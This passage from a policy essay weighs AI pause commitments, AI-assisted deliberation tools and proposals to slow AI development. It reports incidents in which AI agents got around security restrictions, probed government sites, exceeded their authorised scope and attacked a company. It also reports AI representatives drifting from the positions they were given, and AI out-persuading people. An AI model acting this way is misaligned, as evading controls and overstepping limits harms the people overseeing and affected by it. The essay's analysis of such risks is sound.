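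Snapback would also be slow for an AI agreement. If AI progress were ten times faster than before, the 30 days would allow about ten months of progress at the old pace, and the full procedure, including the 35-day dispute stage, would allow about 21 months. An AI agreement would have to stop development when a country gave notice and let the parties argue afterwards.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

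AI companies' safety policies are the closest existing parallel to a trigger for an AI pause. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next capability threshold. Anthropic wrote the thresholds itself and could amend them.

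Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so a pause now depends on rivals' progress as well as on the danger.

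Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure. It provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with external review, and lists commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. Anthropic had revised it four more times by 8 July.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. In the company's defence, it announced the change openly, and a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors continue. But competition was the most likely reason for a company to want to escape the pledge, so a pledge it could drop because of competition gave little protection. The pledge lasted two years and five months. South Africa's negotiators had guarded against such a reversal by prohibiting any amendment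 to their principles.

The revised promise may be easier to keep because it requires less. But several companies with similar policies could all continue, each citing the others as justification.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026, mostly after its AI agents got around security restrictions. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

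On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its highest. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but because Astra had crossed the threshold, it kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

After another incident later that month, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

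These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes accept delay in a competitive market. METR and another outside group published reports on one of the incidents, but OpenAI decided when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart. Its condition for resuming is its own confidence, which no outsider can check.

### The White House accord

The US government has also relied on voluntary commitments. An executive order in June 2026 allowed federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed, according to Fortune (2026). More than three months later the government still had not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had met its conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish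 the framework.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. None of the three measures is a promise to stop training, so the accord has no trigger that would oblige the companies to stop. The auditors could still be useful if they published their findings, because any later agreement with a trigger would need someone outside the companies to report when the trigger had occurred.

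### Larger stakes

The evidence about how agreements are designed is probably the part of this record that applies best to AI. A party can stop an agreement more easily when its consent is needed for the agreement to start than when it must win a majority to prevent it. That should hold for AI as it does for sanctions, provided that someone other than the objecting party can carry out the result.

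The cases are much weaker evidence about whether a dominant country would give up power. Iran was much weaker than the countries that restored the sanctions, and the clause they used has never applied to a permanent member of the Security Council. A follower in MacAskill's project would need a clause that worked against the United States, which left the Iran deal when its government changed and has never ratified the test ban. A leading state also has no authority above it comparable to the courts and regulators that companies face.

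The company pauses may be better evidence about safety commitments than about promises to share power. OpenAI stopped when its own systems had escaped its controls, and a government that feared losing control of its AI would have a similar reason to stop. A promise to share the gains is different because keeping it helps someone else. In the earlier worked example, the leader gains 25 units by cutting its final offer after the follower's position has collapsed. The company record includes no test of a promise like that. If Fearon's account of shifting power is right, promises to share the gains will fail before safety commitments do.

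Governments could get better evidence by rehearsing a pause. The test-ban organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, but in November 2026 it rehearsed them in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. The parties to an AI agreement could stop their largest training runs for a day under inspection. This would show how long a pause takes to begin and whether inspectors can tell that it has begun, though not whether the leader would stop when it had much to lose by stopping.

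## Can AI-assisted deliberation shorten the second stage?

If governments start the second stage late, or can't count on a pause, they could still try to finish it faster. Forethought, in arguing for postponing the final terms, already assumes that AI will help people deliberate by then. AI-assisted deliberation means using AI to inform, mediate, summarise or draft when groups make decisions. Researchers have tried it in experiments, and governments already use simple forms of it. The time it saves depends on how much of the second stage AI can do for people, because they still need time to read, argue and change their minds.

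### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Its developers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

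The system copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person privately and then proposes a text for everyone. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each spends five minutes writing a private paragraph. The system turns the paragraphs into several group statements, which the participants rank. Everyone then writes a private critique of the winning statement, the system produces revised statements, and the participants rank those too. One round takes about 15 minutes.

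The system combines two language models with a voting rule. One model writes candidate statements, for example 32. The other uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system then runs a ranked-choice election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winner. The rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, and because it uses only the order of people's preferences, nobody gets extra weight by exaggerating a dislike. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the system's success to this simulated election.

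To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six. One member of each group became the mediator, received training and was promised a bonus for statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI statement to the human one 56 per cent of the time. The AI statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no critiques to work from.

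Agreement also rose over the rounds by about eight percentage points, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. If so, the AI's main advantage is speed, since it produced a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

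Tessler and his co-authors then recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit, which the researchers expected to be more entrenched, did not change.

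### Mapping opinions

Polis, an online consultation tool, can include far more people than a mediated group. Participants submit short statements on a question and vote on each other's statements, but can't reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. In Taiwan, the public consultation process vTaiwan used Polis in 2015 to ask how the government should regulate Uber. People who disagreed about the company could agree on matters such as insurance, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules the following year. Collecting the votes took only weeks, so other steps took up most of the time.

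Polis uses only statements that participants submit, so it can't write a compromise that none of them has thought of. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) introduces a method that uses a language model to write new statements. The method aims to produce a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in proportion to its support. Suppose 100 people answer a survey and the list has room for five statements. If a group of 20 would all agree with the same possible statement, the list must include a statement that at least one of them agrees with.

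The researchers first prove that their procedure would meet this kind of standard if a model could perfectly determine how much a given person would agree with a statement and which statement would best suit a given group. They then test how close real language models come. According to *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a follow-up paper, the original team used the method to produce five statements representing Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

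Such a list shows constitution-makers where people disagree, but they still have to choose between the positions. It would be useful early on, when they don't yet know what the public cares about. It would have helped Nepal's parties less, because they already knew what divided them.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The most demanding use of these methods so far took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024 with more than 100 civil society peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first met separately online. About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

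Participants wrote statements anonymously and voted on each other's. The organisers scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. A statement with 95 per cent support on one side and 30 per cent on another scores 30, while one with 70 and 65 per cent scores 65. This gives each side equal influence even if one sends more people. A language model combined the best statements into a short list, reviewers from each side checked the wording, and everyone voted on the result without AI involvement.

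The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support on every side. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84 per cent support. The separate dialogues had prepared for this by asking each side which statements or actions it would not accept. For example, Israelis objected to any justification of the attack of 7 October. After some discussion, the organisers agreed that nobody should defend the attack as morally right, but that people could still explain its causes.

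Konya and his co-authors say that merging politically sensitive statements can take months of negotiation, and that the language model reduced this to a few hours. Each cycle of dialogue still took a few weeks, because the organisers had to give participants a week or two of notice, keep the dialogue open for several days for those who had missed it, translate and review the texts, and hold the vote.

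### Later experiments

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the Habermas Machine study, but related experiments have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money among charities while an AI system guided the discussion. The AI did not significantly increase consensus in either of two studies, though participants preferred having it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI with novice human mediators. The AI was significantly better at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs, but there was only marginal evidence that it helped people find deals that left both sides better off.

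Trade-offs are important in constitutional bargaining because one party may care most about provincial powers and another about the electoral system. But suggesting a trade-off is much easier than getting a party's leaders to accept it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a more limited role, in which AI prepares the parties and writes a summary for a human mediator to review before the meeting, and warns that the summary could misrepresent a party's interests.

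### AI that negotiates for people

All these methods still need people to write, read and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on AI-mediated deliberation, because a faster mediator does not reduce the participants' work. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them.

AI agents can already bargain in large numbers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then carried out about 120,000 negotiations. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied AI buyers and sellers haggling over the prices of consumer products. In such tests, the person on each side is easy to identify and has a fairly simple goal, whereas a political party's delegates may disagree about its goals and discover some of them only when they see an offer.

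AI representatives may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave AI agents the beliefs of people who had discussed a reasoning problem, and had the agents repeat the discussion. The AI groups reached more consensus than the human groups. This may be partly because the agents did not keep to the beliefs they were given. Those set up to reason about the problem went from 11 per cent correct to 85 per cent during the discussion, as they drew on the model's own ability. In a constitutional negotiation, an AI representative could similarly follow the model's judgement instead of its party's and accept terms that the party would reject. Parties could require their own members to approve every deal, but this would bring back much of the delay.

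### Government consultations

The clearest evidence of time saved on a public task comes from the UK government, whose Consult tool sorts replies to public consultations by theme. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, doing this by hand takes months and can cost up to £100,000 per consultation. In 2025 the government used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, a number close to the 64,000 proposals that Brazilians reportedly sent to their constitutional assembly. National Technology's *Government reveals AI sped up decision to axe Ofwat* reports that the AI took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

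Consult also seems to be about as accurate as people. The F1 score measures how well two sets of labels match, with 1 for a perfect match. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, and 0.74 for human reviewers compared with each other. Elizabeth Greenberg, a technology journalist, reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This second comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular.

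Sorting responses is a small part of a consultation. People still had to write the responses, and the review's policy experts still had to decide what to recommend. Human checking now takes 22 of the 24 hours spent on sorting, so a faster AI could save at most two more hours.

### How much time could AI save?

A formula called Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of speeding up part of a program, captures this limit:

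new duration = old duration × ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If AI makes 60 per cent of a 24-month second stage ten times faster, the stage takes 24 × (0.4 + 0.06) months, or about 11. The 40 per cent that AI can't speed up takes 9.6 of those months.

| Share that AI can speed up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
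|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6 months | 19.7 months | 19.2 months |
| 40% | 19.2 months | 15.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 60% | 16.8 months | 11.0 months | 9.6 months |
| 80% | 14.4 months | 6.7 months | 4.8 months |
| 90% | 13.2 months | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

The share of the work that AI speeds up matters more than the size of the speedup. If AI does 60 per cent of the work in a 24-month process ten times faster, making that work instant would save only 1.4 more months, while raising the share to 80 per cent would save more than four. Better AI during a takeoff would therefore help little if it only did the same tasks faster. To finish the process within a four-month window, negotiators would need AI to speed up about 93 per cent of the work tenfold.

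Which work belongs in p is a matter of judgement. Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier, who have advised constitution-makers, argue in an abstract on The Living Library that the steps of constitution-making need different degrees of popular participation, and that AI could prudently help with some of them. Nobody seems to have measured how long each kind of work takes, so the division below is only an illustration. It assumes a tenfold speed-up for work AI can do and none for the rest.

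| Work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing delegates and agreeing on procedure | 3 months | 3 months |
| The public reads, meets and replies | 3 months | 3 months |
| Sorting and reporting the replies | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Drafting, translation and legal checks | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Preparing options for negotiators | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Leaders bargain and win over their supporters | 5 months | 5 months |
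| The public studies the text and votes | 4 months | 4 months |
| Total | 24 months | 15.9 months |

AI speeds up nine of the 24 months here, so p is a little under 40 per cent. For p to get close to 60 per cent, AI would also have to make the leaders' bargaining ten times faster. The experiments don't support this yet, since the AI mediators improved agreement only modestly or not at all. Raising p to 80 or 90 per cent would mean shortening the time the public has to respond to the text and study it before a vote, which would require something like AI representatives or a decision to give people less time.

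A planner should therefore expect AI to cut a two-year second stage to about 16 months, and to 11 if bargaining also speeds up. If AI progresses at ten times its old pace, 16 months still bring about 13 years' worth of progress, and 11 months about nine. The saving could determine whether the stage finishes in time if the takeoff lasts a year and a half, but not if it lasts six months.

These estimates could be too low, because the formula assumes that each step starts only after the last one ends. With AI, drafters could revise the text every week as replies came in, so consultation and drafting could overlap. The estimates could also be too high if AI makes amendments and submissions so easy to write that the parties produce far more of them. And AI saves almost no time when a party is stalling or, as in Libya and Yemen, rejects a finished draft.

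AI might also improve a short process without shortening it. A tool like Consult could probably have given Iraq's drafting committee the public's views before the deadline, though it could not have made up for the months the committee worked without Sunni Arab members.

### Errors and bias in summaries

Delegates who rely on AI summaries may never see an argument the AI left out. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of AI summaries of European Parliament debates, distinguishes inclusion bias, which leaves some groups out, from hallucination bias, which misstates their positions. A group can more easily spot a false account of its views than prove that a summary gave it too little space.

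AI summaries seem particularly likely to underrepresent small minorities, which a constitution has to protect. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two policy questions and had several language models summarise them. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The researchers suggest that models overlook views that appear rarely, as some models did when summarising the responses on tariffs.

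The Habermas Machine avoided this problem in small groups. Where participants disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average. Their views had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the versions revised after participants' critiques. But a minority of two in a group of five is easier to represent than 20 people among 1,000, and Tessler and colleagues tested no group larger than five. They think newer models could handle a thousand opinions at once, but this would increase the risk of overlooking rare views.

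The organisers of the Israeli and Palestinian dialogue assumed that the AI would make mistakes, so they had people from each side check its output and held a final vote that did not depend on it. This seems the best safeguard, but a vote cannot restore a good statement that the AI left out. To catch omissions, each group would also need to search the original submissions for its own views, which would take up some of the time the AI had saved.

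### Control of the model

Whoever runs the AI can influence the result through choices that look technical. In the charity experiment, one version of the facilitator reduced the share of the money that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had to argue against the charity. How much people agreed did not change significantly.

The voting rule inside a mediator is one of these choices, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that developers could change it to amplify minority voices. Sunni Arabs in Iraq would have had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the weight under a rule that counts every person equally, and a third under one that counts every community equally, as the peacebuilders' dialogue did. Constitution-makers fight over this question, so they can't leave it to a software supplier.

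*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections. Volpe argues that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, which does not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data and the choice of target also embody views about what deliberation is for. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents drafted a legal text and listed the articles that needed a human decision. It concludes that someone would still have to decide what the agents should debate.

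In MacAskill's project, the board that controls the AI would be a party to the negotiation. The 2026 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* objects more broadly that a few private firms are writing the rules for AI without input from citizens. It calls for independent civil society groups to build systems that show the sources for every answer and let people reverse every error, and says such practices are already in use at state scale in Taiwan.

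The parties would have some protection if they did not need the leader's best model. Tessler and colleagues found that a system they specially trained from an older, smaller model did better than a newer, larger general model that was only given instructions. If this holds for other tasks, negotiators could use an open model that every party can inspect. Each party could also run the same submissions through its own system and compare the results. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator that follows a readable rulebook and cites the rule behind each decision, which would make such checks easier. Its developers tested it on 894 people in two studies and caution that it is a research prototype, not validated for high-stakes use.

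### Persuasion

Even if the mediator is neutral, the parties can use AI to persuade delegates and voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

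The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

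The advantage came mainly from speed. The AI replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Limiting speed and length might therefore protect a constitutional debate, but the limit would be hard to enforce outside official channels. It would also conflict with the aim of saving time, because the speed that lets an AI brief a delegate on 50 amendments in a minute also lets it overwhelm the delegate with arguments for one side.

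The effects of competing persuaders might partly cancel out. This is more likely if every side has AI of similar quality, which a project with a monopoly on the best systems would prevent. The experiments also measured opinions on single policies immediately after text-only conversations, so the effect on a vote held weeks later could be smaller. It would be safer to allow enough time before a referendum on final terms for the effect of a single conversation to fade and for people to hear the other side.

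### Would people accept the result?

People can agree with an AI-written statement and still distrust a process run by AI. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments endorsed statements they knew an algorithm had written, but they had already agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one run by people, and expected it to be of lower quality. People who saw more risk in AI were more reluctant, so a process that relied on it could attract mainly those who like the technology.

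The weaker side may have the most to lose from AI-assisted deliberation. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. When the AI rewrote the junior member's messages to hide who had sent them, junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The senior members discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine. Counterarguments that the AI posted as its own worked better because they made dissent feel more normal. A small country might therefore prefer to speak for itself and use AI only to prepare.

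*Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose the chance to build relationships that meeting in person provides. This would be a serious loss for former enemies, who need to build trust. Delegates who agreed on a text in a week through private exchanges with an AI might have little idea whether the other side meant to keep to it.

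Haste also affects the public. If Eisenstadt and colleagues are right, a referendum on an AI draft can't make up for excluding the public from the drafting. The Japanese came to accept a constitution written in haste, but they had decades to get used to it. The best use of AI may be to shorten the work between public stages and leave those stages at full length, as in the 16-month example, so that people have as long to consider the terms as they would without AI.

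### From small groups to hostile parties

Nobody has shown that these methods work when hostile parties write a constitution. The British participants discussed one question at a time, for about 15 minutes, with nothing at stake for them personally. At that speed, a group could get through 200 disputed constitutional questions in 50 hours if it could settle each one separately. But constitutional questions depend on each other. For example, a party may accept strong provinces only if the courts are independent.

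Many of the groups used to test AI-assisted deliberation don't disagree to begin with. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in groups of three. Among the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, 53 per cent had no members with opposing views. The Habermas Machine's groups disagreed at the start in about 77 per cent of rounds, but its developers say participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. A delegate with orders to stall would instead critique every draft to delay agreement.

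The Israeli and Palestinian participants disagreed about matters of life and death, but they were volunteers who already worked for peace, and neither government was negotiating. Konya and his co-authors found that people agree more easily on vague statements than on concrete ones, which matters because a peace agreement would have to specify borders and dates. The participants' call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest support of the ten final statements, though it still reached 84 per cent on every side.

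Official negotiators have used the simpler tools. The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues of this kind, including one to support ceasefire talks in Libya. Mediators can use them to learn what the public wants, but armed factions can still ignore the results.

AI also can't make a party keep its promises. Within a day, an AI mediator might find a split that both sides sincerely endorse, but the leader could still gain by breaking the agreement once the follower's position had collapsed.

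## Could AI development be slowed to make time?

Even if AI cut a two-year second stage to 16 months, a one-year takeoff would end first. Governments could instead lengthen the takeoff by slowing AI development. Proposals range from a 14-day wait at one company to a worldwide halt of several decades. Most advocates want the time mainly for safety research, so a slowdown could end before anyone had agreed on how to share power.

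### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, he wrote, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argues, "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment, which means getting AI to do reliably what its developers intend. He comes closest to making the case for a second stage when he adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

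Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and they might need exemptions from antitrust law to coordinate. Their governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Amodei suggests checkpoints rather than a halt. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, a model that reached a defined capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. His essay also links to a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

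On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt, and that regulators could also block the training of models that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei proposed no specific thresholds for blocking training.

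Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period lengthens each cycle of the feedback loop. If a takeoff needed six cycles, 90-day waits would add about 18 months and 14-day waits would add 12 weeks.

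The real delay would probably be much shorter, because the company could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects. If the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout the takeoff, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

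These are medians from one group's model, and the uncertainty is wide. But they suggest that the proposed waiting period would give less time than Iraq's assembly originally had for drafting. Lifland likes the idea but wants longer waits. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little.

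### Stopping and starting with a lead

A country that was far enough ahead could make time without anyone else's agreement. MacAskill argues for giving a multinational project a monopoly partly because a project with a large lead can pause to deal with a problem and resume while it is still ahead.

The size of the lead limits how long the leader can pause. If a rival follows the same path seven months behind, as Finke estimates for China, the leader can pause for a total of seven months before the rival catches up. A faster takeoff doesn't add to this, because the rival also speeds up when it reaches the same point. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan report on his second essay. A leader that used its whole lead for one pause might fit in a process as long as Iraq's, but not one as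 long as South Africa's.

The lead might last longer than these figures suggest. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. But the lead could also disappear overnight if a rival stole the leader's model. Since the leader alone would decide when to resume, other countries would have time to talk but no assurance of finishing the talks before development resumed.

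### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario for a much longer slowdown. The scenario, which is a recommendation and not a forecast, has the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, said development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

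Under the deal, companies could not use AI to set off a rapid intelligence explosion. They would publish their training methods and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries could then catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what they were doing.

Governments could track new chips because few companies design them and few factories make them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Equipment to verify how these centres are used would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one.

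To discourage cheating, each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would build its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build in Canada. Each side would also control kill switches in the other's chips. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added and return roughly to where they started.

Ten years would have been enough even for Nepal's second stage. Plan A also addresses the problem of shifting power. In the earlier worked example, the follower lost because its fallback collapsed during the first stage. A follower with comparable AI and a switch to turn off the leader's data centres would keep much of its bargaining power. But only the United States and China would hold the switches at first, so smaller countries would depend on those two countries.

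The decade would not be calm, however. In the scenario, economies grow so fast that governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, so workers would have little leverage. Kokotajlo expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt", and in Libya new factions made a settlement much harder. Negotiators would do better to finish in the first few years than to count on all ten.

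### A halt that could last decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. Its draft agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times that many calculations. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

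The draft would also restrict research into more capable general AI, because better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing power. The group thinks the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Countries would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Penalties for violations would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways.

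Whether to restrict research is a major point of disagreement with Plan A, which has companies publish their algorithms. One reader of the announcement objected that somebody would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's group replied that Plan A includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. Banning researchers from sharing ideas would have drawbacks, including making it harder for the public to judge the risks.

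The table compares the proposals. The times are rough and come from people who support some kind of slowdown.

| Proposal | Time it might buy | Enforcement | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 2 to 4 weeks | The company's own choice | Studying a model before it helps build the next one |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | US law and a regulator | The same |
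| A pause by the United States alone | About 6 months before a Chinese company catches up | The US government | Safety, or talks on a longer slowdown |
| Amodei's three steps | 1 to 2 years, he hopes | Outside evaluators, law and international agreements | Alignment and testing |
| Plan A | About 10 years | Inspections and kill switches that rivals control | Alignment and spreading power |
| The draft agreement | Possibly decades | Chip tracking, research limits and sanctions | Alignment |

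The slowdown's purpose determines when it ends. The draft would lift its restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods work. The proposal adds that leaders may also want to require progress on other problems, including the concentration of power. Countries that wanted a second stage should insist on such a requirement. Otherwise the restrictions could end, and development could speed up again, while they were still negotiating.

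### What builds up during a slowdown

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is the most detailed published criticism of Plan A. The plan holds back software but lets companies keep adding chips, and in its scenario the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Kokotajlo's group estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year might therefore last two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, or a day if it broke down in 2040.

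The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out. By the logic of nuclear deterrence, China would leave American data centres alone if the United States cheated, because an attack would bring retaliation against its own. An attack would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A government that hesitated for a few days might act too late.

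Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would conflict with the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in November.

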